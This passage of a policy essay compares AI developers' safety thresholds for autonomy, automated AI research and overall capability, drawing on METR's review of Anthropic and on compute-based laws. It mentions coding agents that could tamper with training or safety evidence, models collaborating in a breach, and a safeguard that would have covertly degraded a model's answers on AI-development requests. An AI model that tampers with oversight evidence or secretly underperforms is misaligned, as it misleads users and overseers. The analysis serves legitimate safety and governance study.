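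This design has an advantage over OpenAI's because access is much easier to check than autonomy. A company can list the passwords and permissions it has given a model, and remove some to lower the risk. Reliance is harder to judge. A team might let a model suggest changes to its security software, then let it make small changes, and a year later no longer review most of them. The model may then have crossed Anthropic's threshold without any new training or release that would prompt someone to check. Customers may come to rely on a model just as gradually, and Anthropic will often know less about that than about its own systems.

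### When the missing condition arrives later

A model's autonomy can also change without new training. GPT-5.3-Codex used compaction, which condenses earlier parts of a long task so the model can continue after its working memory fills up. When the model stopped before finishing or output a request for a hint, Irregular used a standard command to make it continue. Better tools of this kind could supply much of the persistence that a model lacked when its developer first tested it.

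OpenAI's Preparedness Framework partly allows for this, because it covers significant changes to how people can use a model. But someone has to notice that a change is significant, and an engineer who writes a short program to restart a model overnight may not see that as a significant change. OpenAI's monitoring of Codex in February covered only internal use through its standard tools.

Several models working together can create the same problem. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the models in the Hugging Face breach collaborated through message boards. One model might track the plan while another does the hacking, so the group could meet both conditions even if neither model does alone. A developer that tests its models one at a time could miss this combination.

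Even a developer that expects problems with autonomy may find them only after people start using the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI saw new kinds of failure that its existing tests had missed, and paused access.

Waiting for both conditions also leaves little time to prepare. Five months after OpenAI began monitoring its internal use of Codex, the monitoring system was still not good enough for a Safeguards Report. If the company starts building safeguards only when it has proof of autonomy, the model may be able to act alone for months before the safeguards are ready.

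A combined trigger is still reasonable for safeguards against a model acting on its own, because that danger requires more than hacking skill. It would be a mistake for safeguards against criminals, who can direct the model themselves. A company that uses a combined trigger should have to show that the second condition is absent, and check again whenever the model gets new tools or wider access. Until it has a test good enough to show this, it should treat the condition as met. Before using GPT-5.3-Codex widely inside the company, OpenAI would therefore have needed monitoring that could stop a harmful action. If the model then turned out to lack autonomy, OpenAI would have put some computing power and staff time into monitoring it would soon need anyway.

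## Does autonomous software engineering justify controls on its own?

OpenAI built GPT-5.3-Codex to write software, but the dispute about it concerned hacking and autonomy. None of the three main policies treats coding skill as a danger in itself. It matters to them because much of AI research consists of writing and running code, so a model that programs well enough could help to build its own successors. (A good programmer may also make a good hacker, but a cyber threshold can deal with that.)

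Coding skill alone justifies closer testing, monitoring of a company's own coding agents, and an early start on security, but not holding a model back. Too much else would have to happen before good code led to a catastrophe.

### From good code to runaway progress

People who worry about coding skill fear that it will lead to dangerous abilities before anyone has built safeguards against them. A model that learns to solve programming tasks would help engineers work faster. Later models would take over research as well as coding, and AI progress would accelerate. Any of these steps could fail to happen.

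Models' coding skill has risen quickly. Researchers at METR time skilled people on software tasks, then work out how long a task has to be before a model succeeds only half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that this length was a little under an hour for the best model then, and had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On that trend, models would have reached eight-hour tasks around the beginning of 2027. The strongest models got there sooner, and now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2, the company's most capable public model, had before its release helped engineers with software migrations that were otherwise infeasible, and had taken 30 hours to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into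 a form that a computer can check.

Test tasks usually come with clear instructions and a quick way to check the answer, but much real engineering does not. A model can therefore get far better at the tests without making engineers much more productive. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), as described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match either increase.

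A bottleneck outside coding would explain the gap. If writing code made up 36% of the work behind a release, and AI made that part 2.8 times as fast, the number of releases would rise by only about 30%, because people would still have to decide what to build, review it and fix what broke.

Research also involves harder tasks, such as choosing experiments and interpreting the results. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems as increasingly integral to research at the leading companies, but a tool can be integral to research without being able to do all of it. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, yet a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

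Even fully automated research might not speed up progress much. Researchers need chips to run experiments, and writing code faster doesn't shorten a three-week training run. Easy ideas may also run out. But there is some evidence against an early bottleneck. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR looked for one at Anthropic and found nothing obvious that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

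Finally, progress has to be too fast for safeguards to keep up. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* gives reasons to expect this. People would find it difficult to supervise a huge volume of automated research well, and that research would probably speed up the development of dangerous capabilities such as cyberattack. But safety researchers can use the same models, and a company can slow down deliberately, as OpenAI did with some of its work in August. Whether safeguards keep up depends largely on how much of the extra speed a company uses for safety work, which no test of the model can measure.

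### How the thresholds moved

The companies have moved their thresholds away from coding and towards the end of this chain. OpenAI's 2023 framework rated solving small coding tasks "medium" on its autonomy scale. In 2025, OpenAI split up that scale and kept only self-improvement as a tracked category. It argued that a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities would be hard to track and perhaps impossible to undo, and that self-improvement needed different tests from the other parts of autonomy.

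Anthropic came closest to having a coding trigger. Version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, set a checkpoint for models that could do a wide range of two- to eight-hour software engineering tasks on their own. The checkpoint was mainly meant to let Anthropic skip harder tests for models below it, because a model that can't do those tasks can't do a researcher's job. Anthropic would aim to have met its ASL-3 security standard, or be close to it, by the time a model reached the checkpoint. It would also share an update on its progress and begin testing for the full thresholds, but none of these steps would have delayed a release.

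The full thresholds required more. If a model could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, the company needed ASL-3 security and a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing misaligned goals. If a model could dramatically accelerate progress, the company needed at least ASL-4 security, which is meant to stop theft by states.

Anthropic's current policy has neither the coding checkpoint nor the entry-level researcher. The table gives the thresholds that the three companies use now.

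| Threshold | What counts | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineering assistant, compared with 2024 | Tighter security |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate standards |
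| Anthropic | Models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | The company's plans for security, logging and testing, and outside review of its risk reports |
| Google, acceleration | Google has used the model to speed up AI development, and progress has substantially accelerated from historical rates | Security level 3, plus a safety case for release and high-risk internal use |
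| Google, automation | The model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost | Security level 4, plus the same safety case |

Google's security levels follow a scale from RAND, a US research institute, on which higher levels mean protection against stronger attackers. Anthropic considers a model's cost competitive if it is no more than five times the cost of the staff the model replaces.

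OpenAI calls the superhuman research agent a leading indicator and the faster generations a lagging indicator. Evaluators could in principle find the agent in tests before it sped anything up, but they can see faster generations only after they happen. Google's acceleration level is entirely a lagging indicator. Anthropic's doubling is between the two, because it includes a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed.

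These thresholds also differ widely in how much acceleration they require. If AI doubled a company's rate of progress, that would meet Anthropic's standard and arguably Google's acceleration level, but fall far below the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical level. All of them require far more than coding skill. Anthropic concedes that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements, like those in its 2025 policy.

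### What it means for progress to double

Progress compounds, so doubling its rate squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, the computing power used in training grows 3-fold in a normal year and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, which together are worth a 9-fold increase in computing power (3 × 3). A company that had doubled its rate of progress would fit two normal years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling the yearly gain to 18-fold would equal only about 1.3 years of normal progress.

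Making researchers more productive might not be enough to double the rate of progress. If computing power still grew 3-fold in a year, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which normally takes three years. If they became 9 times as efficient, double the usual rate, the total gain would be 27-fold and overall progress would be only 1.5 times as fast. Anthropic notes that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress. Staff reports of working twice as fast are therefore weak evidence that a company has crossed the threshold.

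Anthropic also requires the current rate to be double what it would expect without significant help from AI, and double the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or chips, explains much of the change, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

This rule requires only a plausible link between automation and the doubling in speed. It sets a stricter standard for the doubling itself, which turned out to matter. Anthropic must observe or expect the doubling, and a merely plausible one does not count.

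### What the companies concluded about their own models

In September, OpenAI rated Astra below High in self-improvement based on five sets of tests. The most realistic used 41 bugs from OpenAI's own research that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41, below the score OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. The other tests covered low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware, training a small language model, further training of open models, and machine-learning competitions. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at training the small model, but OpenAI pointed out that this doesn't show it could design and run training at the scale of a frontier model.

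The debugging result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's definition of High. An assistant who could fix three-quarters of the bugs that had delayed experienced researchers would probably count as a very good mid-career engineer. OpenAI could answer that such an engineer does much more than debug. But the High level describes a model's effect on researchers, and the evidence in the system card consists of test scores rather than measurements of how much faster OpenAI's researchers were working.

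Anthropic decided several times between July and November that it had not crossed its threshold. In July, it said that Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers. In September, it judged that Mythos 5.1 was still well below its human staff. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic made the same decision about Mythos 5.2 in November.

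Anthropic was probably right about replacing staff. METR (2026) tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 and thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research. However, METR found it substantially better than Anthropic's previous model at tasks with checkable answers, mainly because it did well at speeding up the training of a small language model.

But progress can accelerate a great deal before a model can replace anyone. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic in May for missing this possibility in its February risk report. METR also thought the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that its staff survey was weak evidence because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that much of the other evidence was not public. Outsiders therefore could not easily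 use it to make up for the survey's faults.

### Had progress at Anthropic doubled?

METR staff later spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

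The central estimate, based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, put the rate of progress at 1.9 times the old rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. On the scale of Anthropic's own example, 1.9 corresponds to a 65-fold gain in a year, and the interval runs from 27-fold to 470-fold. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

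METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

These figures give Anthropic a reasonable defence. If progress was 1.9 times as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, then without AI it would still have been about 1.18 times as fast. AI therefore made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. The threshold in Anthropic's policy is a doubling relative to what the company would expect without AI's help, so on these numbers Anthropic was below it. But the numbers are very rough, and the top of METR's range would put Anthropic above the threshold.

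Anthropic's public account is harder to defend, because its readers could not tell how close the company's estimate was to a doubling of its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company publicly described a significant speed-up from AI that fell short of doubling its pace. In the private version of the report, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a twofold speed-up. It thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

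METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that Anthropic's models posed a low catastrophic risk in mid-July, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed what METR calls the early warning threshold. Mowshowitz used METR's findings to object to the decision on Mythos 5.2, though he accepted Anthropic's judgment on biological weapons and, tentatively, on misalignment.

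The objection is persuasive as a criticism of the rule. Anthropic could follow the rule's wording and still act as if a doubling it thought plausible had not happened. When OpenAI was similarly uncertain about Astra's hacking skill, it added safeguards. If Anthropic had applied the same standard to research speed, it would have had to act as if it had crossed the threshold in August.

Crossing the threshold would have had some limited consequences. At a minimum, an outside expert would have had to review any heavily redacted risk report, and METR was already reviewing the relevant part. The larger commitment, to delay development and deployment as needed, applies only if Anthropic also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. Any delay would last until Anthropic had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained or no longer believed it had a significant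 lead.

### Google and the forecasters

Google can use its own rate of progress as evidence about its thresholds. It reasons that outsiders are unlikely to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so its own experience should show what its models can do. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt. The company said its internal measure of capability had risen steadily, and it attributed one Gemini 4 model's above-trend score to more computing power and investment.

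A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, seemed to take a different view. In an interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Both accounts could be true if AI was doing a growing share of the work while the overall pace stayed the same. But if the pace had increased since October, Google would have reason to reassess its acceleration level.

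The 88% figure is strong evidence that the automation level hasn't been reached, since people were still involved in most code changes. It is much weaker evidence about acceleration, because a researcher who steers ten coding agents may get much more done than one who writes everything by hand.

Some forecasters expect the remaining human role to shrink soon. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reported that all its authors now thought that AI capable of replacing the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one lab's research. The forecast is a reason to prepare, but because it relies mainly on that estimate, it adds little independent support to such measurements.

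### Too early or too late

Almost every frontier model would cross a coding threshold early. Mythos 5.2 would almost certainly pass Anthropic's old two- to eight-hour checkpoint, yet METR still doubts that it can fully automate AI research. If the checkpoint had required a halt, it would have stopped much useful work long before the danger it was supposed to signal. It would also have applied equally to fixing a hospital's booking system and designing the next frontier model.

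In June 2026, Anthropic tried to restrict AI research without restricting coding in general. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 described safeguards on frontier language model development. A commenter in Hacker News' *System Card* discussion quoted the original version, which said that Fable 5 would become less effective at requests such as building the systems that train frontier models or designing AI chips, and that users would not be able to see this happening. Two days after publishing the card, Anthropic revised it to describe a safeguard that passes such requests to one of its Opus models instead.

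This restriction on customers is much better targeted than a limit on coding, and it might slow down a developer with weak safeguards. But Anthropic also had a commercial reason for it, since its terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. The restriction also doesn't limit research inside Anthropic, where METR measured the acceleration.

A threshold based on the rate of progress has the opposite problem, because it is crossed only after progress has sped up. METR published its view of Anthropic's mid-July models in early November, nearly four months later. Its staff spent 11 weeks on the assessment, and if their estimate is right, Anthropic made as much progress in that time as it would have made in about 21 weeks at its old pace. The evidence is also hard for others to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October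 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Some industry leaders want to prepare sooner. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a statement whose signatories include the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence and senior figures from OpenAI and Google. The signatories say that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing it. Such tools would be much less useful if governments started developing them only after progress had visibly doubled.

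The rate of progress is still worth tracking because it measures the danger more directly than any coding test. A company might also find it harder to dismiss a year of unusually fast progress than a high benchmark score. The criticisms mostly show that each kind of threshold suits different obligations. An early, broad trigger does little harm if it only requires more testing. A late trigger for a halt is acceptable only if strong security and monitoring are already in place when the threshold is met.

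### What coding skill alone can support

Once a model can do a day's programming without help, its developer should test whether it can also do research. Testing costs much less than training the model, and a false alarm does little harm. Anthropic's 2025 checkpoint was sensible for this purpose. The closest rule in its current policy depends on use instead. Anthropic must cover an internal model in its risk reports if it deploys that model for large-scale, fully autonomous research. That rule is useful, but it applies only after the company has handed research over to the model.

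The developer should also start measuring the speed of its research at that point, while AI still has little effect on it, because a baseline is hard to reconstruct later. Part of the gap between METR's estimates of 1.9 and 1.4 may come from doubt about Anthropic's earlier scores, and better records could have reduced that doubt.

Coding skill is enough to justify monitoring inside the company as well. A coding agent working on a company's training systems might be able to change how the next model is trained, or tamper with the evidence people use to judge whether it is safe. Anthropic describes both dangers in its threshold for misaligned AI. An agent could do this without being a brilliant researcher, as long as it can write convincing code and has access to the right files. Companies give agents that access because they code well.

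The case for security controls is less clear. Strong protection for model weights takes a long time to build, so a company should begin early, as Anthropic planned to do at its checkpoint, but it should have better evidence before adopting the most expensive protections. Google expects research acceleration to come from whole systems of models built into how a company works, so a thief who took only the weights would benefit less. It therefore recommends a lower security level for a model that accelerates research than for one that could automate a whole team's work.

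Coding skill alone doesn't justify a halt or a general restriction on who may use a model to write software. Such measures would burden millions of ordinary users, while the danger comes mainly from a few companies with enough chips to turn faster coding into faster AI progress. To justify a halt, a company would need evidence that the model can speed up AI research, such as strong results on hard tests of research ability, or a sharp acceleration in the company's own progress that more staff and computing power cannot explain.

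## Would a measure of overall capability work better?

A company that tracks its overall rate of progress is already measuring more than one skill. A policy could go further and trigger all its obligations when a single measure of overall capability reaches a limit. This works well for deciding which models and developers deserve scrutiny, but poorly for deciding whether a model is dangerous in a particular domain or which safeguards it needs, because models with the same overall score can have very different abilities.

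### How to put one number on a model

Training compute is the easiest measure to calculate. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, just over the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

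A composite index measures results instead of effort. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. It grew out of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which "stitches" many benchmarks together onto one scale, even though few models have taken all the same tests. The method comes from education, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

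score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(C − D)</sup>)

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the slope, which sets how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Two of Epoch's benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, both have a difficulty of about 145. A model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML but 72% on ARC-AGI, which has the steeper slope. Epoch estimates all three quantities together from benchmark scores alone, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. A regulator could impose obligations on every model above, say, 150.

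The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis uses a simpler method, a weighted average. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge a quarter of the weight each. These categories contain nine evaluations, each weighted between 5% and 15%. If a model gains 40 points on an evaluation with a 10% weight, its total rises by only 4 points.

In a weighted profile, the weights are chosen to suit a purpose. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* does this for professions. Its finance index gives 30% to carrying out multi-step office tasks and 25% to business knowledge, based on how often real jobs need each ability. A regulator could build a similar profile for cyberattack, with heavy weights on building exploits and attacking whole networks. This profile would be much more sensitive to hacking ability than a general index,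 but it would in effect be a single-capability trigger that uses a broad test.

A profile doesn't have to use an average. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose rating a system on its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of the domain where people use it, and its purpose and safety record. The highest tier on any of these determines how restricted access should be, so low ratings in other areas can't offset a high one.

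### The case for an overall score

Skills that look unrelated tend to improve together. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two tests put the models in the same order. The median was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for tests in different categories.

Researchers can also look for a single component, the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. If 12 tests were unrelated, it would capture little more than a twelfth of the variation. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) both used Artificial Analysis data, so their results are not fully independent. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gathered scores from company reports and outside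 evaluations. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analysed the data behind Epoch AI's own index, and *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) covered tests for AI that deals with the physical world.

| Study | Data | Variation that one component or factor explains |
|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 model configurations, 12 benchmarks | 79.4% |
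| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* | 12 benchmarks | 55.2% |
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About half |

These are large shares. Krakauer notes that one component typically explains 40 to 60% of the variation in tests of human intelligence. Even the physical tests measured much the same thing as general ones, since their main component had a rank correlation of 0.952 with that of a separate set of general tests.

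An overall score can also predict results on a benchmark it leaves out. Zhu withheld each of four benchmarks of office and agentic work in turn and predicted its results from the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation. Using three factors instead of one number raised this to 81%, but with some prediction methods the extra factors made the predictions worse.

Averaging also makes a score more precise, because random errors partly cancel out. If each of Artificial Analysis' nine evaluations had an independent error of about 6 points, the index's weighted total would have an error of only about 2. A regulator could also get an overall score cheaply, since developers and outside groups already run general benchmarks on most major models, whereas a good test of weapons advice needs biologists and volunteers in a laboratory.

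Averaging does not remove errors that all the tests share. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise their models for benchmarks, which makes the index overestimate some models' capabilities.

The best argument for an overall measure, though, is that it might catch dangers nobody has listed. A sudden jump in general ability is at least a reason to look for new threats.

Cybersecurity offers some support for this. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute sees hacking skill increasingly emerging from general gains in areas such as autonomy and programming, without developers explicitly training for it. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* is more cautious, reporting that further gains in hacking could follow quickly if this is happening. Either way, a company that sees a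 large rise in a model's overall ability should expect its results on cyber tests to have changed.

### Why a strong correlation is not enough

Much of the correlation between test scores comes from comparing old models with new ones. Models from 2026 do much better than models from 2020 at almost everything, so any two tests will rank them in roughly the same order. But a company deciding about a new model already knows that it is better than those of 2020, and needs to know whether it is unusually good at something dangerous compared with other recent models.

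Zhu found that release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. Adjusting for release date reduced that factor's share of the variation common to the tests from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no reduction. Krakauer found that, on four benchmarks, one component explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models from September 2024 onwards, when companies began releasing models specialised in reasoning. The second figure is based on four models, so it is only weak evidence that skills are becoming less correlated.

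A measure of overall capability can miss models that are unusually good at one dangerous skill, even when the two are highly correlated. Suppose hacking skill has a correlation of 0.68 with overall ability, the median that Epoch found between categories, and scores follow a bell curve. About one in twelve models with exactly average overall ability would then be better at hacking than 84% of all models. At a correlation of 0.79, it would be about one in twenty. That is accurate enough for choosing an office assistant, but not for a safety rule, which is meant to catch these exceptions.

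The figure for hacking might be lower, because the studies mostly tested other skills. Zhu's 12 benchmarks covered academic knowledge, scientific coding, finding information in long documents, following instructions, and office and agentic work. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* says the general index includes "almost no cybersecurity benchmarks", and Artificial Analysis' nine evaluations include no test of cyberattack or weapons advice. A developer could greatly improve a model's hacking without directly changing either score.

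The safety of an aggregate trigger also depends on why skills rise together, and Epoch describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on many tasks, so developers can't improve one skill much without improving the rest. In a "contingent" world, the skills are separate, and developers pay to improve all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look almost the same in both worlds, but an aggregate trigger would be much less safe in the contingent one because a developer could choose at any time to train only for hacking.

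Epoch found a little evidence for the contingent world. After removing the main component, it found a smaller one that it named "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it. They did well at tasks that require using software and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. GPT-5 was at the opposite end. The component was only borderline significant, but it matches Anthropic's known focus on coding agents and suggests that a company's priorities can shape what its models are good at.

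An overall capability score also reveals little about a model's behaviour. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that capability scores had weak or negative correlations with scores on safety tests, which covered topics such as bias and privacy. Combining both kinds of test into one index would make the index worse, because a good privacy score could offset a rise in dangerous ability.

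### Models that break the pattern

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, shows how far capability in one domain can exceed the trend. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into a separate index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead. A regulator who had inferred hacking skill from the usual pace of progress would have expected a model this skilled about seven months later than it arrived.

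Some people had thought the two models were equally good at hacking. According to Epoch, this was partly because they were looking at results for an early version of Mythos Preview, and partly because both models scored near the maximum on several older tests. Newer, harder tests then revealed the gap. A general index would have been even less likely to reveal it.

But a domain index can hide differences too. Epoch's cyber benchmarks mostly measure how well a model builds exploits for known flaws. Mythos Preview was clearly a major advance on that skill, but it was much less clear that it was better at finding flaws. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program, tried the model, it reported five flaws, of which only one was real, and that one was minor. Companies using Mythos Preview did find many more flaws than before, but they had also started spending far more on looking. Judging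 whether a model can both find and exploit flaws in an attack requires separate results for each skill.

Conversely, a trigger that required cyber safeguards for any model leading on general benchmarks might have raised a false alarm over Google's Gemini 3. At release it was the best model on 19 diverse benchmarks, but Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the attacks in CyScenarioBench, a test from the security lab Irregular that requires a model to carry out an attack from start to finish. Anthropic's later Mythos 5 completed 36.7%. Gemini's score is weak evidence that it was bad at hacking, however, because GPT-5.3-Codex also failed all of Irregular's multi-stage attacks, and OpenAI treated that model as High in cybersecurity.

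Models with the same total score can also differ widely in ordinary skills. In a snapshot of Artificial Analysis' index by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, Mistral Large 4 has a total of 26.0, with 40.6 in knowledge work but 13.0 in science. Another model could get the same total by scoring 26 in every category. If science scores were related to a model's ability to help someone make a weapon, the second model would be more worrying.

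A sensible trigger based on overall capability would have covered both OpenAI's Astra and its specialised version, GPT-6 Cyber, because Astra was already one of the most capable general models. GPT-6 Cyber is therefore a weaker counterexample to such a trigger than it seems. However, the trigger would not capture the difference between the two models, which is the reason to restrict GPT-6 Cyber to a smaller group of customers.

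The more serious gap is that a measure of overall capability can miss small specialised models. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may get a low overall score despite being very capable in its own domain. The security startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw is much easier than building a working attack, so this does not make those models as dangerous as Mythos Preview. But one important part of the skill may already exist in models that no limit on overall capability would catch.

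The same gap exists in biology, where a model that learns only from genetic sequences might be useful for designing a pathogen but unable to answer a simple question about history. Toh and Jain would put systems that specialise in high-consequence domains such as biological design in a higher tier than general systems of equal capability. Similarly, the US executive order of 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations for most models but 10<sup>23</sup>, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Lawmakers can adjust an aggregate trigger this way only if they already know which domain they are worried about.

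### Laws that start from compute

The EU and California already have laws with aggregate triggers, and New York's is due to take effect in 2027. All three laws use training compute to define which models or developers they cover.

| Law | Compute limit | Other conditions | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> operations | The European Commission can also designate models below the limit | Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
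| California's SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | The fullest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a risk framework, report on new models and on critical safety incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | A similar revenue test | Similar to California's |

The EU's rule is the most flexible. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission can reject the argument.

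The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it should consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computing power used in training
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
- benchmark results and other evaluations, including how autonomous the model is, how easily it learns new tasks and what tools it can use
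- its reach in the EU market, with a presumption of high impact at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

This list is closer to a holistic assessment than to an average, because the Act assigns no weights to its items. It allows the Commission to act on an efficient or specialised model below the compute limit. But the Commission has to notice the model first, and the law covers only general-purpose models, so a system that only designs proteins would probably fall outside this part of the Act.

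SB 53 uses fixed thresholds, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The heaviest duties, including publishing and following a framework, apply only to developers that also meet the revenue test. This test spares small firms paperwork, but because it measures the company rather than the model, a startup with one very dangerous model would face lighter duties than a large company with a safe one.

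New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The version the legislature passed in June relied more on cost. It applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations if the computing power cost more than $100 million. It also covered smaller models distilled from these, meaning trained to imitate them, if the computing power for distillation cost more than $5 million.

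Compute works well as a trigger because lawyers and engineers need to know early whether a law applies. Before training, a developer can't know how well a model will advise a terrorist, but it can estimate whether training will reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Compute also suits the duties it triggers, because every developer of a very large model can test it, report incidents and protect its weights, whatever the model turns out to be good at.

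A compute figure doesn't help anyone choose between filters for biology questions and tighter containment during cyber tests, so OpenAI's legal framework works in two steps. It first uses the compute thresholds in California and EU law to determine which models it covers, then applies separate risk tiers for cyberattack, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework has no compute threshold. Microsoft's 2025 policy also had two steps, but the first used general benchmarks instead of compute.

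### Why a compute limit gets out of date

A fixed compute limit becomes a less accurate measure of capability as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. In Anthropic's illustration of a normal year, algorithms become three times as efficient. At that rate, a model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would need about 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> next year and 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> the year after. Soon after that, a developer could build it without reaching even the EU's limit.

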